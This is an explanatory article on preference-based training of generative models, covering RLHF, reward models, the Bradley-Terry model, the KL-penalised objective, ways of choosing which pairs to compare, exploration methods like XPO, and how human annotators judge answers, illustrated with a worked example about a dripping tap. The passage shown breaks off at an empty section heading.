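# Generate, compare, train: how preference comparisons steer language and image models

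## How one turn of the loop works

Preference-based training adjusts a generative model, such as a chatbot or an image generator, using judgments about which of several outputs is better. For language models it comes after pretraining, the long first stage in which a network learns to predict the next word in a large amount of text. A pretrained model can continue a text fluently but makes a poor assistant. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how two models responded to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B, with only pretraining, named George W. Bush and then went on to governors, treaties and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, which had several further kinds of training, stopped after a two-sentence answer.

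The best-known form of preference-based training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became famous with ChatGPT. By 2026, according to Lambert, it is one part of a longer sequence. Developers first use instruction tuning, which trains the model to imitate good answers, and then preference training. They often then add reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the result.

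### One prompt, followed through

Suppose the prompt is "My kitchen tap drips all night. What can I do until the plumber comes?" The model assigns a probability to every possible string of words and draws its answer from that distribution, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Researchers call the model, viewed as a probability distribution over outputs for a given prompt, the *policy*. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and reward.

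The model then generates three answers. Answer A says to close the valve under the sink. Answer B suggests putting a sponge in the basin to deaden the noise. Answer C explains how washers wear out but suggests no fix. Each is a *candidate*, an output generated so that a judge can compare it with others. Someone reads A and B side by side and picks A. The record of the prompt, the candidates and the winner is a *comparison*. The *judge* makes the choice and can be a paid annotator, a user, another model or an automatic check.

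Training then adjusts the network's numerical weights to make A more probable for this prompt and B less probable. Because the same weights produce every answer, the change also affects other prompts, as intended. The next answers come from the altered policy, a judge compares them, and the process repeats. One full turn (generate, compare, train) is a *round*.

Most systems put a *reward model* between the judge and the update. This network learns from the comparisons to give any output a numerical score. Systems use one because the policy generates more outputs than annotators could read. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used at most about 60,000 human comparisons per task, while the policy generated two million outputs during training. The reward model scored those outputs, and in one version of the experiment the researchers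 retrained it 19 times on new human comparisons as the policy changed.

Developers differ widely in how often they repeat the loop. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described the recipe behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They noted that collecting comparisons and updating the policy can go on continuously, but most of their comparisons came from models that had not yet been through reinforcement learning. Anthropic and the developers of Meta's Llama 2 repeated the loop more often, typically giving annotators a new model about once a week, according to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023).

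### Why compare at all

Telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than producing a good one, as Lambert points out, and this applies to model judges as well as human ones. That is a reason to collect comparisons instead of having people write good answers for the model to imitate. Some tasks are also impossible for people to demonstrate. Christiano, Leike and colleagues used comparisons in 2017 partly because people can recognise a simulated robot's backflip but can't steer the robot through one.

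The other alternative is to ask for a score, say from 1 to 10. But a scorer has to apply the same standard from the first item to the four-hundredth, while choosing between two items doesn't require remembering how earlier ones were judged. *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (2020) makes this argument for judging dialogues. Ziegler and colleagues found in early trials that people struggled to give consistent, fine-grained scores.

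Measurements from neighbouring fields mostly agree. In *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), people judged computer-generated gestures by both methods. The reliability coefficient between raters was 0.77 for pairwise choices and 0.62 for rating scales, and the choices took about six seconds less per page. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) also found comparisons faster and more consistent. In *QuRating* (2024), GPT-3.5 showed a similar pattern when judging the writing style of documents. The rank correlation between its ranking and the researchers' own was 0.79 when it compared pairs and 0.61 when it graded documents singly.

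This tendency has exceptions. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) reports a test with two model judges and 300 situations. On the traits that the researchers wanted to train, the two judges' verdicts correlated at 0.71 when they compared answers directly and at 0.36 when they scored each answer separately. For quality, however, separate scores already reached 0.59 among one policy's answers, so comparisons had less room to improve agreement. Agreement also doesn't show that the judges are right, since they may share a bias.

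An inherent weakness of a comparison is that it shows only that the winner is better than the options it was compared with. If the judge sees B and C but never A, B wins, and training pushes the policy towards sponges.

### From choices to scores

To turn a pile of choices into numbers, most methods use the *Bradley-Terry model*. It assumes that each output has one score $r$, and that the chance of winning a comparison depends only on the difference between the two scores, through the logistic function $\sigma$:

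$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If A, B and C have scores of 1, 0 and −1, then A beats B with probability 0.73, B beats C with probability 0.73, and A beats C with probability 0.88. About 27 judges in 100 should therefore pick the sponge over the valve, and their votes help establish how far apart the two scores are. If every judge chose A, the best-fitting gap would be infinite.

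Only differences count. Scores of 101, 100 and 99 would predict exactly the same choices, so a reward of 1 means nothing by itself.

The assumption is stronger than it looks because it requires odds to multiply. If A is favoured over B by about 2.7 to 1, and B over C by the same odds, then the model has A favoured over C by about 7.4 to 1, whatever real judges prefer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, therefore treats the formula as a workable approximation and does not claim that human values are literally a single number.

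The idea is old. The psychologist Louis Thurstone studied paired comparisons in 1927, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model in 1952, and the Elo ratings of chess players use the same principle. In the 2000s and early 2010s, researchers on "dueling bandits" studied how a system should choose actions when it learns only which of two actions did better, and others trained simulated agents using human rankings. Christiano and colleagues applied this work to deep neural networks, and Ziegler and colleagues extended it to pretrained language models.

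### How far the policy should move

With scores in hand, the obvious plan is to make the policy produce whatever scores highest. Applied without restraint, this would have it answer A every time. It would also invite trouble, because a reward model's scores are reliable only for outputs resembling those it learned from. So the usual objective includes a brake:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

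Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ an output, and $\pi$ the policy. The first term is the average score of the policy's outputs. The *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model that the trained policy has to stay close to, usually the model as it stood before preference training. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new policy is from the reference. It is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the new policy's outputs. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the new policy favours outputs that were unlikely under the reference. A larger weight $\beta$ penalizes this divergence more strongly, which keeps the new policy closer to the reference. Researchers call the whole second term the *KL penalty*.

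Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy's outputs among those the reward model can score accurately, and it preserves variety by stopping the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. Ziegler and colleagues add a third reason from their style tasks, where the annotators judged only the style and the penalty kept the text coherent and on topic.

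The objective has an exact solution, which takes only a few lines to derive. Put both terms under one average, so that the quantity to maximise is the mean of $r - \beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns this into minimising the mean of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) - r/\beta$. Now define a new distribution

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{w(x,y)}{Z(x)}, \qquad w(x,y) = e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

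where $Z(x)$ is the sum of $w(x,y)$ over all possible outputs, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The expression to minimise is then $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The policy has no influence on $Z(x)$, and a KL divergence is never below zero and reaches zero only when its two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$ itself. In words, the new probability is proportional to the reference probability times exp(reward/β).

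For the dripping tap, we consider only answers A, B and C, and assume the reference policy gives each a probability of one third. With $\beta = 1$, the multipliers are $e^1 = 2.72$, $e^0 = 1$ and $e^{-1} = 0.37$. Dividing each by their sum, 4.09, gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

| Answer | Score | Reference | After update, β = 2 | After update, β = 1 | After update, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
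| A (valve) | 1 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| B (sponge) | 0 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| C (washers) | −1 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

The ideal update still leaves C a 9% chance because the penalty grows with the policy's distance from the reference. At $\beta = 1$, the updated policy has an average score of 0.58 and a penalty of 0.27, for a net of 0.31. A policy that always answers A scores 1 but has a penalty of 1.10, for a net of −0.10, which is slightly worse than no training.

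The result also depends on the reference. If the reference had given C probability 0.8 and A and B 0.1 each, the same scores and the same $\beta$ would produce 0.41 for A, 0.15 for B and 0.44 for C. The worst answer, C, would still be the most common. An answer to which the reference gives probability zero stays at zero, however high its score, because the ideal update only reweights answers the model could already give.

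Real training only approximates this. $Z(x)$ sums over every possible output. In the style experiments by Ziegler and colleagues, which used 24-token continuations and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (words or pieces of words), that means more than $10^{112}$ outputs. Practical methods either make many small updates using sampled outputs or, like the direct preference optimisation (DPO) of Rafailov and colleagues, rearrange the formula so that $Z(x)$ cancels.

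### Whose outputs, and when

A comparison is *on-policy* if the current policy, or a very recent version of it, generated the candidates, and *off-policy* if another model did. *Online* training collects new comparisons of the policy's outputs as the policy changes, while *offline* training uses a dataset of comparisons fixed in advance.

In practice, online data is usually on-policy and offline data is usually off-policy, and papers such as *Humanline* (2025) use "online" to mean both online and on-policy. The choice of algorithm doesn't determine either property. Gao, Song and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* that DPO, which most people classify as an offline method, works online when a judge can evaluate new outputs during training.

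Researchers differ on which answers count as on-policy. Gao and colleagues count answers from the starting model as off-policy from the first update onwards. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) still counts them as on-policy, and Lambert observes that practitioners stretch the term to cover the current family of models. Many systems are also neither fully online nor fully offline. They collect a large batch of comparisons and train on it for a while before collecting the next, which *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) describes as only partially online.

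"Online" causes the most confusion. Ziegler and colleagues used it for runs in which people kept labelling new outputs. In their offline runs, people labelled only outputs from the original model, though the policy kept generating new answers that a frozen reward model scored. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this second arrangement online because the policy being trained supplies the samples. *Reinforcement Learning in the Era of LLMs* (2023) follows the older usage and describes ordinary RLHF as offline in practice, since the human labels exist before training starts. So when an experiment finds that online training works better, it's worth checking whether it used fresh human judgments or only fresh samples.

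### What has to be true for this to work

The mathematics does not guarantee that the judge's choices match what people want, because the formulas raise the probability of whatever wins the comparison. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure fitted the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers. Adding more judges does not solve this. If half of them live in flats where they can't reach the valve, the pooled score for A describes neither half's preference. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes more generally that pooled comparisons do not recover a neutral human preference, and that the resulting score depends on how the designers sampled and combined the votes.

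The Bradley-Terry model gives each output a single score, so it can represent only preferences that fit a single order. If a majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no three scores can reproduce the pattern. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) gives this restriction as the reason for methods without scores.

Old comparisons can become less informative as the policy changes. Under the uniform reference, 56% of randomly drawn pairs include answer C. After one ideal update at $\beta = 1$, only 17% do. Much of what the first batch of judgments established therefore concerns an answer that the policy now seldom gives. Ziegler and colleagues worried about the opposite gap, in which a reward model trained on the original model's outputs has to score very different ones. If the policy begins to produce an answer D that no judge has seen, the reward model will still score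 it, and the next update will use that score.

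## Generating candidates and choosing which to compare

Before any judging, the developer has to decide which prompts to use, how many answers to generate for each, how random those answers should be, and which model or models will generate them. Eight answers to one prompt make 28 possible pairs, and thirty make 435. Few developers can collect a judgment on every pair, so they also need a rule for choosing which pairs to compare.

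### Filling the pool

The usual control on randomness is the *temperature*. At temperature $T$, the sampling software raises the probability of each possible next token to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, a temperature of 0.8 changes them to about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.003. Lower temperatures therefore make the candidates more alike. Many developers also use top-k sampling, which discards all but the k most probable tokens at each step. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, drew candidates from the top five tokens but tested the finished model with only the top one. A policy that always takes the top token gives the same answer every time, so it cannot supply two different candidates for a judge to compare.

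Candidates can also come from models other than the policy. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) collected answers from 30 open-weight models in 12 families and told each model to focus on helpfulness, truthfulness or honesty, chosen at random. These answers vary much more in quality than repeated samples from one model, but most of them are off-policy.

The choice of prompts matters too, because generation is slow. *OPTune* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that generation took 72% of the running time in one online DPO system, while training took 28% and scoring with a reward model took 0.1%. *OPTune* saves time by generating new answers only for the prompts whose current answers scored lowest, and reusing old answers for the rest. It focuses on these prompts because the lower-scoring half had supplied 68.6% of the gain in reward from one round to the next.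 Some of that gain may be luck, since a prompt that drew two poor answers will usually draw better ones next time. Still, this method beat regenerating answers for the same number of randomly chosen prompts, and training ran 1.27 to 1.56 times faster.

### What one vote can reveal

Two candidates can be too similar to be worth comparing. Asghari and colleagues gave their model a comment about water intake and asked whether its sentiment was positive or negative. The sixteen answers included "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." A judge's choice between these two does not help classify the comment. Another pair, "positive" and "Neutral.", differed in substance.

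A pair can also be too easy. If one answer to the dripping-tap question recommends closing the valve and the other is gibberish, the vote is predictable, so it adds almost nothing to the reward model.

We can quantify both problems with the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose an answer's score is some measurable feature, such as its number of correct steps, multiplied by an unknown weight. If two answers differ by $d$ in that feature and the better one wins with probability $p$, one vote provides $p(1-p)d^2$ units of Fisher information, the standard measure of how much an observation narrows down an unknown quantity, here the weight. If the true weight is 1, this equals 0.0025 for $d = 0.1$, 0.20 for $d = 1$, 0.44 for $d = 2.4$ and 0.09 for $d = 6$. In this example, a vote is most informative when the better answer wins about 92% of the time.

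Statisticians have long used general criteria of this kind to design experiments. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that the classical criteria ignore the structure of preference learning, and propose replacements that needed fewer labels on real-world preference datasets. All such criteria concern how precisely the scores can be estimated from votes. In experiments, votes that give better estimates do not always train a better policy.

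### Random pairs, and best against worst

The simplest rule is to draw two answers at random and send them to the judge. Choosing pairs this way takes almost no computation, and it is the baseline that any other rule should outperform.

A developer with a reward model can instead score all $n$ candidates and pair the highest with the lowest. Five candidates per prompt is common. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, found that results stalled or fell as they raised $n$ from 5 to 200. With normally distributed scores, the lowest of five draws lies on average about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of 200 about 2.7, so the losing answer becomes less typical as $n$ grows.

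To find the best positions to compare, the researchers marked seven points in each prompt's score distribution: the minimum, the maximum, the mean, and one and two standard deviations either side of the mean. They trained four models on each of the 21 possible pairings, producing 84 policies, and tested them on AlpacaEval 2, in which an automatic judge compares a model's answers to 805 questions with fixed reference answers. In most cases, the best pairing was an answer two standard deviations above the mean with one two below. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this gave a length-corrected win rate of 48.2%, about 3 points higher than pairing the maximum with the minimum. Pairing the same strong answer with one only one standard deviation lower gave 34.6%. The maximum-minimum pairs also produced the lowest training loss, which suggests that the policy overfitted to easy distinctions.

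The practical recipe uses the lowest-scoring of five random candidates as the loser and the highest-scoring of all $n$ as the winner. If scores are roughly normal, the loser is typically much less than two standard deviations below the mean, so its exact position probably matters less than avoiding the extreme low end.

In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee and Balcan (2026) identify a related trade-off for reward models. A larger $n$ widens the gap between winner and loser but reduces *connectivity*, the extent to which comparisons link different outputs. Without those links, a reward model cannot place outputs on a common scale. They also show that when both answers come from the same candidate set, generally no single set of Bradley-Terry scores fits the data exactly, though the mismatch shrinks as $n$ grows.

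### Disagreement among reward models

Another rule looks for pairs on which several reward models disagree. Christiano and colleagues tried this in 2017 with mixed results. Asghari and colleagues revived it in a cheaper form, attaching 100 small scoring networks, each with different random starting weights, to one shared language model. For each prompt, the procedure is:

1. The policy generates 16 answers, which make 120 pairs.
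2. For every pair, each of the 100 networks predicts the probability that the first answer will win.
3. The software calculates the variance of those 100 predictions and sends the pair with the highest variance to the judge.
4. After 64 such choices, the software updates the networks and the policy.

Variance distinguishes pairs that all the networks predict are toss-ups from pairs on which their predictions differ. If all the networks predict 50%, the variance is zero, and one more vote will provide little information. If half predict 90% and half predict 10%, the average is still 50% but the variance is 0.16, and any vote will be evidence against half the networks.

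### Small margins and early labels

Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) used no extra reward models in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*. Rearranging the formula for the ideal update shows that a policy implicitly gives each answer a score of $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that is the same for every answer to that prompt. Subtracting one answer's score from another's cancels the shared term and leaves the policy's own predicted margin.

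They trained Llama-3-8B on 10,000 examples from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and then sampled eight answers to each new prompt. A fixed reward model, PairRM, replaced the human annotators. From each prompt's 28 pairs, they selected one for PairRM to label, choosing the pair with the smallest predicted margin, the pair with the largest, or a random pair. Training on the smallest margins worked best, followed by random pairs and then the largest margins. The policy's own ranking matched PairRM's on only 55% of the small-margin pairs, which is close to chance, and on 63% of the large-margin pairs.

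Over three rounds, models trained with small-margin selection improved steadily, while those trained with random selection improved for a round or two and then declined. Yang and colleagues also compared three ways of dividing 30,000 prompts for labeling between the rounds, using small-margin selection in all three.

| Prompts in rounds 1, 2 and 3 | Win rate judged by PairRM | Win rate judged by GPT-4 |
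|---|---|---|
| 5,000, 10,000, 15,000 | 19.06% | 12.05% |
| 10,000 each | 19.57% | 13.11% |
| 15,000, 10,000, 5,000 | 19.41% | 13.49% |

They recommend allocating more of the budget to the early rounds, because a better early policy generates better candidates later. Both judges ranked the late-heavy schedule last, but they disagreed on whether the early-heavy schedule beats the even one. The largest gap in this table is also only 1.44, and Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) warn in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* that changing only the random seed can move win rates on chat benchmarks by 3 to 4 points. The reasoning therefore supports the recommendation more than these figures do.

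### Knockout comparison

Some judges can compare two answers but cannot score one reliably. Research on dueling bandits offers ways to find the best answer using only comparisons. In *Towards Improved Preference Optimization Pipeline*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) use a simple knockout. A model judge compares the first two answers, then compares the winner with the third, and so on. Finding the best of $M$ answers takes $M-1$ comparisons, so five answers need four comparisons instead of the ten needed to compare every pair.

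The shortcut assumes that preferences are transitive (if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C) and that the order in which the judge reads two answers makes no difference. A noisy judge violates the first assumption. With Bradley-Terry scores of 1, 0 and −1 for the three tap answers, the valve answer wins the knockout 64% of the time if it plays in the first match and 77% if it enters last, because it then needs only one win.

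With five answers sampled per prompt at temperature 0.8, training Llama-3.1-8B on knockout winners improved its AlpacaEval win rate by 15% over training it with DPO on a reward model's picks. The two methods used different judges as well as different selection procedures, and a 70-billion-parameter judge gave better results than an 8-billion-parameter one, so some of the gain probably comes from better judging.

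### Nine rules on the same prompts

Melikidze and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, applying nine rules to the same UltraFeedback prompts and pool of 30 models. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO on each resulting dataset, and separately trained a reward model. A large language model served as judge. The table shows gains over the starting model in percentage points. The policy column averages four benchmarks covering mathematics, instruction-following, truthfulness and chat.

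| Rule | Answers judged per prompt | Gain for the policy | Gain for the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 2 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Best of four against a random one of the others | 4 | 3.6 | 28.7 |
| Best against worst of 30 | 30 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| 32-billion- against 0.6-billion-parameter model, larger assumed to win | 0 | 13.7 | 10.0 |
| Most uncertain outcome (InfoMax) | 2 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
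| Two likely winners (double Thompson sampling) | 2 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| Safest winner against its most dangerous rival (MaxMinLCB) | 2 | 1.6 | 23.0 |
| Likely winner against likely loser (DRTS) | 2 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| Largest plausible gap (DeltaUCB) | 2 | 12.0 | 33.9 |

InfoMax, double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB, all from the dueling-bandit literature, did worse than random pairs for training the policy. Double Thompson sampling, for example, randomly draws two sets of scores consistent with the evidence and picks the top answer under each. This is a good way to find the best answer, but it usually pairs two strong answers, and DPO gained little from such pairs. DRTS, which the researchers devised, instead pairs the top answer under one set with the bottom answer under the other.

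The no-judge rule produced the best policy but the worst reward model. The researchers attribute the weak reward model to a lack of variety, since every pair compared outputs from the same two models. The rule also did much worse when they replaced DPO with two similar training methods.

The two groups measured different margins, which may explain why these results seem to contradict Yang and colleagues' finding that small margins work best. Yang and colleagues used the policy's own prediction, which was often wrong, so a pair with a small predicted margin could still have a clear winner according to the judge. Melikidze and colleagues used a reward model that was continually updated on the judge's verdicts, and their candidates came from models of very different ability. Pairs that the judge can rank but the policy cannot would fit both findings, though neither group tested that combination.

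### How many labels selection saves

With DRTS or DeltaUCB, Melikidze and colleagues needed 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons to outdo 60,000 random ones. The reduction was smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 comparisons to match the full dataset without active selection. The method reduces only the judging, because all 30 models still have to answer every prompt.

Asghari and colleagues report a larger reduction in the number of comparisons needed. Starting from a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, their method used fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match conventional offline training on 200,000. Choosing which pairs to compare accounts for only part of this reduction. Their method also updates the policy after every 64 comparisons, while the baseline takes all its candidates from the original model. A version with frequent updates but random pairs also beat the baseline. They project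 that a million comparisons with their method would match a billion with offline training, but this extrapolates a fitted curve to 5,000 times the size of the largest dataset they used.

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion for online DPO. They tested models of up to 7 billion parameters with several automatic judges, from a weak reward model to GPT-5. Active selection brought no consistent gain in win rate over random pairs, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. However, it sometimes prevented large drops in general ability. When they trained Gemma-2B to be harmless with one of the judges, random selection cut its accuracy on general benchmarks by an average of 9.6 points, with a standard deviation of 15.9 between runs, while active selection left it unchanged.

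Their rule picked the prompts on which the policy's answers were least predictable, then the pairs for which the policy itself predicted the *largest* margins. Yang and colleagues had already found that such pairs do worse than random ones. The negative result is therefore good evidence against that rule but weak evidence against selecting pairs by small margins or by disagreement.

None of these four studies collected new human choices, so a tenfold saving with paid annotators remains unproven. Asghari and colleagues simulated the judge with a reward model trained on real human feedback, which picked winners at random with the probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry model. The scoring networks assume this kind of judge, but people tire and have habits that the formula leaves out. Yang and colleagues note that they treated every pair as equally expensive, although some take people longer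 to judge. Close calls probably take longer, which would reduce the savings from any rule that selects them.

### Answers that the policy seldom gives

A selection rule can only choose among answers that a model has already written. If the policy gives the valve answer a probability of 1 in 1,000, that answer has a 1.6% chance of appearing at least once in 16 samples and an 18% chance in 200. Repeated rounds of training can make rare answers even less likely to appear, because a policy's answers tend to grow more alike.

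Xie and colleagues construct a problem with only two possible answers, where the reference policy rarely gives the better one. They prove that online DPO, gathering one comparison per round, can remain well short of the best policy for $\tfrac{1}{2}e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds, which is about 260 rounds at $\beta = 0.02$ and 134,000 at $\beta = 0.01$. Fresh samples do not help, because the policy keeps sampling the answer it already favours.

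The standard remedy in reinforcement learning is *optimism*. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) describes it as acting as if the world were better than current estimates suggest, within the limits the data allow. The system therefore tries untested options that might be good, and it learns something useful even when they turn out badly.

Exploratory preference optimisation (XPO), the algorithm of Xie and colleagues, brings optimism to DPO with one extra term. In each round the current policy writes one answer to a prompt and the reference policy writes another, $\tilde y$. A judge picks the winner $y^+$ over the loser $y^-$. The next policy is the one that minimises

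$$\alpha \sum_{i} \log \pi(\tilde y_i \mid x_i) \;-\; \sum_{i} \log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_i^+ \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i^+ \mid x_i)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_i^- \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i^- \mid x_i)}\right)$$

over all the comparisons so far. The second sum is the ordinary DPO loss, which falls as the policy comes to favour winners over losers. The first is the exploration bonus, and $\alpha$ sets its strength. Minimising it lowers the probability of the reference policy's typical answers. That probability has to go somewhere, and the DPO loss resists moving it to answers that resemble known losers. It therefore tends to go to answers that the comparisons have not yet ruled out.

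The formula for the ideal update shows why this counts as optimism. It can be rearranged as $\beta\log Z(x) = r(x,y) - \beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, where the left-hand side is the best value of the KL-penalised objective that any policy can reach on prompt $x$. If a typical answer's score $r(x,y)$ stays fixed, lowering its probability amounts to assuming that the best value is higher, and so that better answers exist elsewhere.

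XPO comes with a guarantee. After $T$ comparisons, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the best policy found so far falls short of the ideal one by at most a constant times

$$(V+R)\,e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\Pi|\,T/\delta)\,\log^2 T}{T}}$$

Here $R$ is the range of the scores, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that training could produce, and $V$ limits how far any of them can depart from the reference. Because of the square root, halving the shortfall takes roughly four times as many comparisons. The important quantity is $C$, the *coverability*:

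$$C = \min_{\mu}\; \max_{\pi,\,y}\; \frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}$$

$C$ is small if a single distribution $\mu$ gives a fair share of probability to every answer that any of the policies might favour. Earlier guarantees used the same ratio with the reference policy in place of $\mu$. If the reference policy gives the valve answer a probability of 1 in 1,000, that ratio can reach 1,000. With only two possible answers, $C$ cannot exceed 2, because $\mu$ can give each a probability of one half.

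For real language models, the weak point of the guarantee is $C$. The general upper bound on $C$ is the vocabulary size raised to the power of the answer's length, and the guarantee is useful only if the trainable policies overlap enough to bring $C$ far below that bound. The proof also assumes a Bradley-Terry judge, a model that can represent the ideal policy, and an exact solution to a minimisation problem that can only be solved approximately in practice.

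The experiment with XPO was small. After three rounds of XPO, Llama-3-8B scored 29.4% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 27.3% for the same procedure without the bonus. On Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, the scores were 27.2% and 24.9%. Both gaps are smaller than the 3 to 4 points that changing the seed can produce.

*Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization* (Jia, 2026) uses a second policy to explore, trained to give answers that differ from the main policy's in ways that past comparisons have not covered. If scores are a weighted sum of $d$ known features, the total shortfall over $K$ rounds grows in proportion to $d\sqrt{K}$, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. Either kind of exploration takes a lot of resources. *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment* (2024) points to the need for frequent human feedback, real-time updates to a large model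 and continuous deployment, and proposes using existing comparisons to reduce the number of new ones.

A developer can also add the missing answers from a stronger model or a human writer. If the reference model gives an answer a probability of exactly zero, this is the only way to get it judged, since the XPO guarantee excludes such answers. Top-k sampling deliberately creates a similar gap. If the valve answer needs a token that ranks sixth at some step, a policy that samples from the top five will never write it, so no judge can prefer it.

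## People as judges

After the model generates candidates, a person reads and compares them. The judgment may be a single letter, A or B, but it depends on what the developer asked for, how the answers appeared on the screen and what the judge had time to check.

### What an annotator does

The chipmaker NVIDIA has published unusually detailed instructions for this job. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, describe how more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions judged 40,476 pairs of answers. Two different models supplied the answers in each pair, and the annotator had to:

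1. Skip the task if it contained personal data, asked for medical, legal or financial advice, or broke one of several other rules.
2. Rate each answer from 1 to 5 for correctness, clarity, complexity, length and overall helpfulness.
3. Choose one of six verdicts, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", or declare neither answer valid.
4. Justify the verdict in 10 to 50 words.

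Annotators could use a search engine but not AI tools. Helpfulness counted most, then correctness, then clarity. In one example, the question is who won the Euro 2024 football tournament. An answer that names Spain but gets the date and city wrong should rank above one that names England and gets both right, because the user asked about the winner.

The first step would keep the dripping-tap question but exclude one from someone who feels depressed, so the dataset largely leaves out conversations in which a bad answer could do serious harm.

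Lambert calls interface design more of an art than a science, and notes that users can think a reasoning model less intelligent if it replies too fast. Most interfaces show two answers, but image generators such as Midjourney show several pictures at once, and Ziegler and colleagues had people pick the best of four texts. Picking one of four shows that the judge prefers it to each of the other three, but it doesn't rank those three, and the judge has twice as much to read as with a pair. The Bradley-Terry model extends to such choices by giving each candidate a winning probability proportional to $e^{r}$. For the three tap answers, these probabilities match those from the ideal update at $\beta = 1$.

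In a long conversation, annotators usually judge only the last reply. If they judge every reply, the conversation normally continues from the one they chose. That could bias a comparison between two models, because the history would increasingly consist of the preferred model's replies. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) avoided this when building Meta's character chatbots for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger (*CharacterFlywheel*) by continuing from a randomly chosen reply. Their annotators' choices were harder to predict in live chats than in finished transcripts. A reward model trained on both matched 65% of the live-chat choices and 75% of the transcript choices.

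### Grades and ties

A scale with an even number of steps has no middle, so the annotator has to pick a side. Anthropic used eight steps in its early work on chatbots, then reduced each rating to a winner and a loser for training. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), an earlier NVIDIA dataset, barred ties to keep annotators from staying neutral and to make them look for small differences.

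Ties returned when the researchers averaged the three verdicts on each pair and rounded to the nearest whole number. On their scale, −1 and 1 meant "slightly better" for one answer or the other, so two slight votes for one answer and one for the other rounded to zero. The researchers left these zeros, 22% of the samples, out of training.

They also measured what a developer loses by ignoring how strongly a judge preferred the winner. Let $\Delta$ be the winner's score minus the loser's, and let $m$ be 1, 2 or 3 for "slightly better", "better" or "much better". They trained reward models, each with one of three loss functions, and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 comparisons with known answers.

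| Loss | How it uses the grade | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$ | Ignores it | 91.5% |
| $-\log\sigma(\Delta - m)$ | Stays high until the gap exceeds $m$ | 91.5% |
| $-m\log\sigma(\Delta)$ | Counts a "much better" verdict three times | 92.7% |

Reducing a grade to a binary label therefore lost about one percentage point here, and only one of the two ways of using the grade recovered it. Grades may also mean different things to different groups of annotators. In HelpSteer3, annotators hired through one company often gave strong preferences, while those hired through another, who judged the multilingual prompts, tended to rate responses as about equal. Wang and colleagues suggest that the companies trained people differently or that the multilingual prompts were easier.

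### Ratings, thumbs and written feedback

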